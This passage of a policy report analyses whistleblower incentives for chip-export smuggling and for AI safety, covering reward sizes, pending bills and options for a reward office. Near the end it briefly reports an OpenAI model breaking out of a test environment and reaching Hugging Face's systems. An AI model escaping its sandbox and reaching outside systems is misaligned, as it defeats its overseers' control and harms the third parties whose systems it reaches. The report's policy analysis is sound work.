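The best-known estimate of a possible award comes from the TSMC case. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. Citing that report, Grunewald calculates that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting the violation when TSMC had made only half of the chips. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $1 billion penalty calculated this way would require at least $500 million in sales.

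Grunewald's calculation takes half of $1 billion and then 30 percent of that. It assumes that the penalty would have fallen in proportion to the number of chips, that TSMC would have paid in full, and that one whistleblower would have received the maximum share. At the minimum share of 10 percent, the award would be $50 million. Under the Senate text, the Secretary could also decide not to pay an award.

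IAPS puts the award for those who discovered the violation at $300 million, 30 percent of the full penalty. The people at TechInsights might not have qualified, because the bill pays individuals, not companies, and by the time TSMC reported the matter, BIS would have had the information from another source. The gap between the two estimates also illustrates the flaw that Leder-Luis found in the False Claims Act. An insider who waited until TSMC had made all the chips could have earned twice as much as one who reported halfway through, even though the early report would have kept half the chips out of China.

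The TSMC case is far from typical. Grunewald puts the median annual total of BIS-related penalties since 1996 at $13 million, adjusted for inflation and including criminal cases. The employee in the running example has an expected loss of $600,000. The table shows what they could expect from a report with a 5 percent chance of success and the maximum award share of 30 percent.

| Fine collected | Award | Value of the award at a 5% chance |
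|---|---|---|
| $500 million (half of the possible TSMC penalty) | $150 million | $7.5 million |
| $29 million (median yearly total since 2011, from IAPS) | $8.7 million | $435,000 |
| $13 million (median yearly total since 1996) | $3.9 million | $195,000 |

So even if one tip led to every penalty in a typical year, the reward would not make reporting worthwhile for this employee. The scheme is therefore a poor fit for well-paid engineers, except in exceptional cases.

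Many of the people who see smuggling have less to lose. With a 20 percent share and the same 5 percent chance, a $2 million fine would be enough to offset a warehouse clerk's expected loss of $20,000. Past penalties may also be a poor guide to chip cases because the goods are so valuable. One illegal shipment worth $100 million could bring a fine of up to $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million.

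### When the smuggler cannot pay

A whistleblower would receive a share only of what BIS collects, and BIS may be unable to collect anything from a small reseller abroad. Suppose BIS fines a Malaysian reseller $200 million but collects only $1 million before the company closes. The award would be at most $300,000, compared with $60 million if the company had paid in full. The servers may be the most valuable property available to seize, so excluding forfeited goods from the award is a serious weakness.

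Foreign governments may help, but they have their own priorities. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud computing company, over alleged false declarations about server purchases. US authorities suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get round them. If Singapore fined a company under its own law, the whistleblower would receive no share of the fine under the American bill.

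Grunewald and IAPS, who both support the scheme, reply that many of the companies involved are large or have assets in the United States. TSMC is one example, and the biggest server makers are typically American. Whistleblowers would therefore have the best chance of a large award if they had evidence that a major supplier knew where its chips were going. Such evidence would be especially useful to BIS, which is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties unless it can show that a company knew about a violation. But the scheme would give people less reason to report a reseller that had deceived an honest supplier, even if the reseller's shipments did just as much damage.

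BIS can also respond to a tip without fining anyone, for example by blocking further exports to a company. That might be the best way to stop the smuggling, but the whistleblower would get no reward.

### Slow cases and start-up money

Export cases can take years. Commerce Department investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), and by 1 December 2026 there were no public charges. If an insider had reported the company in 2024, the bill's 60-day deadline would have passed long ago, but there would still be no fine to share with them.

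The case later moved to the Justice Department, which could make an award less certain. The Senate text covers fines under the export control law, so a conviction for a different crime, such as fraud, would not count. The House version would let the Secretary pay awards for related cases that other US agencies bring.

The bill would set up an Export Compliance Accountability Fund to pay for the scheme out of penalties. Grunewald and IAPS argue that BIS already collects enough in penalties each year to get the fund started within a year or two. But the Senate text allows the fund to receive penalties only from cases that began because of a whistleblower's information or depend on it. Most of the penalties BIS collects now would probably not qualify, so the fund could remain empty until a whistleblower's case succeeds.

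This should not prevent BIS from paying awards, since each successful case would bring in more than its award costs. Paying the staff who must review reports from the first day is harder. The Senate version would take that money from the bureau's existing budget, so until the first fines arrive, BIS would have to move people from other enforcement work or review tips with too few staff. At the end of each year, any money in the fund beyond the estimated cost of outstanding awards would go to the Treasury, whereas the House version would keep at least $100 million in reserve.

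After paying all outstanding awards, BIS could spend the fund's money on general enforcement. IAPS worries that this would give the bureau a reason to pursue unjust penalties, and suggests limiting the fund to awards and the scheme's running costs. That would remove the incentive, but it would also leave less money for an agency that needs more investigators.

### What the Treasury already pays for

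Some people who report chip smuggling can already earn an award from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which deals with money laundering. Congress set up FinCEN's whistleblower scheme in 2020 and extended it to sanctions violations in 2022. It offers 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. BIS has encouraged people with information about export violations to use it.

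FinCEN's scheme pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. IAPS says the scheme can then cover some related export violations, but a civil penalty from BIS alone does not count. An employee could qualify if a reseller laundered the proceeds of smuggled chips through an American bank and the Justice Department prosecuted it, but not if the reseller only lied about the buyer and BIS fined it.

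The TSMC case might fall into this gap. Huawei is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, but selling to a company on that list does not in itself break Treasury sanctions. A TSMC insider would probably have needed evidence of money laundering or another financial crime to earn an award from FinCEN. The new bill would remove that requirement.

### Where the bill stands

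Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. That July, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked the Commerce Department to outline a reward scheme for BIS, as Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025) reports. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced the House version in November.

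The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026. According to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), the committee also approved bills to raise civil penalties for export violations, give the government ten years to bring a case and station more export control officers abroad. Higher penalties would increase the possible awards, and more officers should improve the chance that a tip leads to a case.

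The Senate passed its bill four weeks later without a recorded vote, after replacing the text with a new version from Rounds. The House received it the next day and held it without sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June Kean offered the House version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the duty to pay and the $1 million threshold.

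Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. The House bill's requirement to pay awards would do more for whistleblowers than the Senate bill's lack of a minimum fine, because few people will risk their career for an award that an official can refuse. Congress could combine the two by requiring BIS to pay for every successful tip, however small the fine. It could also count seized chips towards the award.

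## Proposals for AI whistleblowers: protection alone or a reward office

The chip bill would pay for reports about exports, but members of Congress have proposed only protection from retaliation for employees who warn about dangerous AI models. Some researchers also want to set up an office that pays AI whistleblowers.

### Protection for reporting a danger

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report:

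- a breach of federal law related to AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology

The danger standard matters most, because the law often lags behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether it was legal, other services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. An engineer who had to wait that long to learn whether a dangerous model broke the law could not give a useful warning.

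The wording comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have decades of experience with it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A tester with results showing that a model helps people make biological weapons could probably meet this standard. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to exclude highly speculative harms, so a researcher's fear that AI in general may one day escape human control probably would not qualify.

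Federal employees who report a danger do not have to show that anyone failed to respond to it. The AI bill includes such a requirement, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to drop it. A developer could add a weak filter, call it an appropriate response and argue that the employee has no protection. The requirement also makes it risky to report a danger early, before the company has had time to respond. Under the bill, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

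Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a manager with the power to act. Someone who told only a manager would be protected, unlike under Dodd-Frank. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

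Double pay is worth much less to an engineer paid largely in equity if a court counts only salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If half is equity and an engineer loses two years' pay, doubling only the salary gives $1.11 million, which just replaces the lost salary and equity. If the court also counts equity, the award would be $2.23 million. The law on unvested equity is unsettled, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly.

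These remedies help only employees who win. In the review of whistleblower laws cited earlier, employees won 21 percent of the retaliation cases decided on their merits. If the employee in the running example had a 21 percent chance of recovering everything, the expected loss would fall only from $600,000 to $474,000. Employees might win more often under the bill, because they would have to show only that their report contributed to the punishment.

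The bill includes no award for whistleblowers. It also sets no fine for retaliation, so there would be no penalty to share even if Congress added an award. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $670 million for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate, but they do not propose giving whistleblowers a share.

### Who and what the bill leaves out

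Outside testers might have no protection. Developers often let independent organisations examine a model before release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership. These testers may discover that a developer is hiding bad results, but they are not its employees or contractors. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the developer can also cut off their access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover anyone with access under a written agreement.

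Many foreign employees also risk having to leave the United States if they lose their job, because their employer sponsors their visa. The bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting these employees stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaint is pending.

The bill also covers only dangers, security lapses and breaches of federal law. An engineer who reported that a developer had broken California's safety rules would also need to show a substantial and specific danger. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that the bill should cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. That would help an engineer who knows that the company skipped a test but cannot prove that the model is dangerous, which may be impossible without the test.

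The bill would make silencing agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but would not forbid developers from using them, so Gitau and colleagues want a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

### An amendment and a competing draft

Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists that as its last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. By late August the amendment had not yet had a vote.

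*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same remedies and also offers no award. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It seems to include the danger standard by referring to the law on federal employees, and a court would have to decide how that reference applies to people at private companies. Copying the Senate bill's wording would avoid this uncertainty.

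The House draft would create more federal rules for employees to report on. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and no developer could knowingly mislead the public about catastrophic risk in the report it publishes with each new model. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A 60-day violation could therefore bring a fine of up to $60 million, which would be the break-even figure in the running example if the draft gave whistleblowers a 20 percent share.

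The same draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. That could remove some of California's safety rules, and possibly the whistleblower protections attached to them. General employment laws, such as New York's section 740, would still apply.

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements but does not mention whistleblowers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill pending in a House committee. Even committee approval may not lead quickly to a vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer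 had reached the House floor by mid-September. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

Protection without payment is still the easier policy to pass. Bullock and Arnold note that a developer can comply by not punishing whistleblowers, and that the Senate bill had met no substantial opposition from the industry by mid-2025. Protection also needs no new agency, while a reward office needs staff, money and rules that carry large fines for violations.

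### The case for a reward office

Beri and Baker make the most detailed case for such an office. They define it as a central body that receives and investigates tips about one industry and offers incentives for them. It could help enforce American AI rules and export controls, or reveal that a country was secretly breaking an international agreement on AI. They know of only one other paper on AI whistleblower policy, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

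To find out what moves people to report, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each one, they used press reports, interviews and academic work to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's job, motives and treatment afterwards. Where some cases lacked evidence on a question, they give a range.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
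|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The whistleblowers could have several motives. Harry Markopolos, the analyst who warned the SEC about Madoff, was the only one who may have acted for money alone. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it.

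The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence against rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. As mentioned in the first section, the sample is biased towards famous, successful cases, which probably makes the wish for anonymity look rarer than it is. The retaliation figures are more useful, although a dramatic punishment may have helped to make a case famous.

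Beri and Baker make ten recommendations, which cover five areas:

- **Money.** Pay a large percentage of the sanction, and set sanctions high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law.
- **Protection.** Ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. At least four of the 30 received death threats.
- **Anonymity.** Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a website, and protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers.
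- **Capacity.** Give the office enough staff and funding to process tips.
- **Trust.** Publicise the office, show that it is effective and give potential whistleblowers advice.

The recommendation on capacity rests on the SEC's experience. Its whistleblower office had 30 to 50 employees in 2023, when it received 18,400 tips, or roughly 370 to 610 per employee. An AI office would get fewer tips, but many would need an expert to judge whether a test result was alarming or routine. Advice for AI companies' employees may also matter more than in finance, because they may not know whether a risk that has not yet caused harm breaks any rule.

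### How large the reward should be

Beri and Baker base their advice on Givati's 2016 model. In their summary, the best reward is larger when the offender gains more by breaking the law and when the whistleblower loses more by reporting, but it must stay below the sanction.

The offender's gain matters because a company will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer could make $1 billion by releasing a model without a required test, and the fine is $2 billion. The chance of punishment must then be above 50 percent to deter the company. If the gain rises to $1.5 billion, the chance must be above 75 percent, so the authority needs a reward that persuades more witnesses to come forward.

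The reward must at least cover the whistleblower's loss, which is $12 million for the employee in the running example. Beri and Baker argue that both the gain and the loss are unusually high in AI. They suggest paying more than the SEC's maximum of 30 percent unless fines are large enough to make up the difference. With a 50 percent share, the employee would break even at a sanction of $24 million instead of $60 million.

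The reward must stay below the sanction, or people could profit by staging an offence (see the section on Britain). If California paid $12 million for reporting a violation that carries the state's maximum fine of $1 million, a developer and an employee could stage the violation, pay the fine and share the remaining $11 million.

Givati's model also gives a reason to worry about false reports that lead to fines, rather than about the total number of false reports. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule, the fine is $50 million, and offenders have a 30 percent chance of paying it. Breaking the rule would lose the company $5 million on average, after counting the gain, so it complies. But if false reports gave honest companies a 15 percent chance of the same fine, complying would cost $7.5 million on average, and breaking the rule would be cheaper. An AI office would therefore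 need to reject false accusations reliably, even if it received thousands.

The risk of false reports also means that paying more to people with more to lose is not always best (see the first section). Beri and Baker warn against starting with very high fines and rewards, because AI companies might use them as an excuse to resist audits. They suggest gradually widening the range of laws the office covers.

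### When there is no fine to share

A reward set as a share of a fine pays nothing for reports of lawful dangers, and it also fails to reward warnings that prevent harm. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had noticed the weakness beforehand and the government had persuaded OpenAI to fix it, there would have been no break-in and probably no fine, so the employee would have earned nothing.

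An authority could instead pay for what the report achieved, such as a new safety test, a repaired weakness or a delayed release, without having to prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened. The table compares four ways to support people who report dangers, using invented figures for an office that receives 100 serious reports a year, of which 20 prove well founded.

| Method | Yearly cost | Main risk of abuse | Evidence |
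|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of $1.2 million per well-founded report | $24 million | Exaggerated or staged dangers | Small payments worked in most laboratory tests |
| Two years' pay for those who lose their jobs | $6.7 million | Reports from people who already expect dismissal | No direct test |
| Legal help worth $50,000 for each serious report | $5 million | Support for weak claims | Indirect evidence that legal costs deter people |
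| One annual prize of $1 million | $1 million | Reports designed to attract publicity | No direct test |

A **fixed payment** of $1.2 million would cover the expected loss of the employee in the running example if a well-founded report had a 50 percent chance of acceptance. The yearly cost would be about a quarter of the $100 million that the House draft would authorise for the federal centre overseeing AI developers. The payment could use the "substantial and specific danger" standard. Employees need only a reasonable belief in such a danger to be protected, but officials should have to confirm the danger before paying.

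Some evidence supports fixed payments. Participants in the main laboratory experiments earned a set sum for reporting rather than a share of a penalty, and most of these payments increased reporting. Britain's competition authority also pays for cartel tips without tying the sum to the fine. But neither the experiments nor the British programme involved judging how dangerous a new technology was. If there is no fine, the reward also cannot be set below it to make collusion unprofitable, so a struggling start-up could stage a danger with an employee and split the money. Limiting payments to reports about large developers would reduce this risk, because they have far more to lose from a scandal than $1.2 million. Small payments would cost less but are the most likely to crowd out a researcher's moral motive for reporting.

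**Income replacement** costs less because it goes only to people who lose their jobs. The figure in the table assumes that six of the 20 lose their jobs and that each earned $557,000 a year. If the employee in the running example could count on this support, the amount at risk would fall from $2 million to about $890,000, and the expected loss from $600,000 to about $266,000. The scheme would have to decide which reports were well founded, but not how much each warning was worth to the public. Someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work might still report a real but minor danger to claim the money. The state could recover the cost from any employer it proved had retaliated.

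Gitau and colleagues suggest another form of income replacement, in which a whistleblower's shares vest early if they win a retaliation case. They compare this incentive to the SEC's awards. Early vesting would cost taxpayers nothing, but the employee would have to win in court first and would then own more shares in the company they had reported.

A **legal-cost fund** pays before anyone knows whether a report is sound, so in the example it would cover all 100 reports. Because the money goes to lawyers, whistleblowers have little reason to invent a danger. AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. GAO's interviews suggest that fear of legal costs stops some people from reporting, but no study has measured how many more would report if someone else paid. A fund would weaken the screening that Casey and Niblett value, because lawyers with guaranteed fees have less reason to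 turn down a weak case. An independent reviewer could do some of that screening after a first consultation.

**Prizes** can reward people for preventing a disaster, but usually long afterwards. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, gave $50,000 to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis 55 years earlier. Someone deciding whether to risk their career could not count on such a prize. A yearly competition would be more predictable, but if 20 well-founded reports competed for one prize of $1 million, the average reward per report would be $50,000.

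Income replacement and legal help look like the best starting point for people who report dangers that break no law. They reduce the loss that keeps people silent, and they offer little to anyone who has not taken a real risk. A share of the fine remains better for serious violations, because the offender funds the reward and the authority has to prove its case.

### Handling secrets safely

A report about an AI danger could contain instructions for making a weapon, details of an unrepaired security flaw or technical secrets worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The Senate bill therefore protects reports made inside the company or to the government, but not to the press. Bullock and Arnold think this is a sensible balance, since a broader law could let disgruntled employees pass secrets to competitors.

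Gitau and colleagues would also protect public warnings if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information. This protection would help an employee whom the authorities ignored, but it should probably cover the warning and not every technical detail, since a researcher can tell the public that a model helps people make a weapon without publishing the instructions.

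An employee who reports a danger to the government in confidence may still face a legal risk. The Senate bill protects only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. If the danger broke no law, a developer could argue that handing over its test results was unlawful, so the bill did not protect the employee. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

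The House draft would set up a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents and limit access to officials who need the information. Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but they would have to explain why and keep the full information for five years, so an investigator could check an employee's claim against it. Officials would have to review every incident report from a developer but could choose whether to read those from members of the public. An employee who took a serious risk to report through the public channel might therefore have their report go unread.

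A reward office would need stricter security than the SEC's, because a leak could expose both the whistleblower and the dangerous information. It could ask for a short description first and collect the sensitive files later through a secure channel, or inspect them at the company. Employees who are unsure whether they have found a real danger can already use AIWI's Third Opinion service to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.
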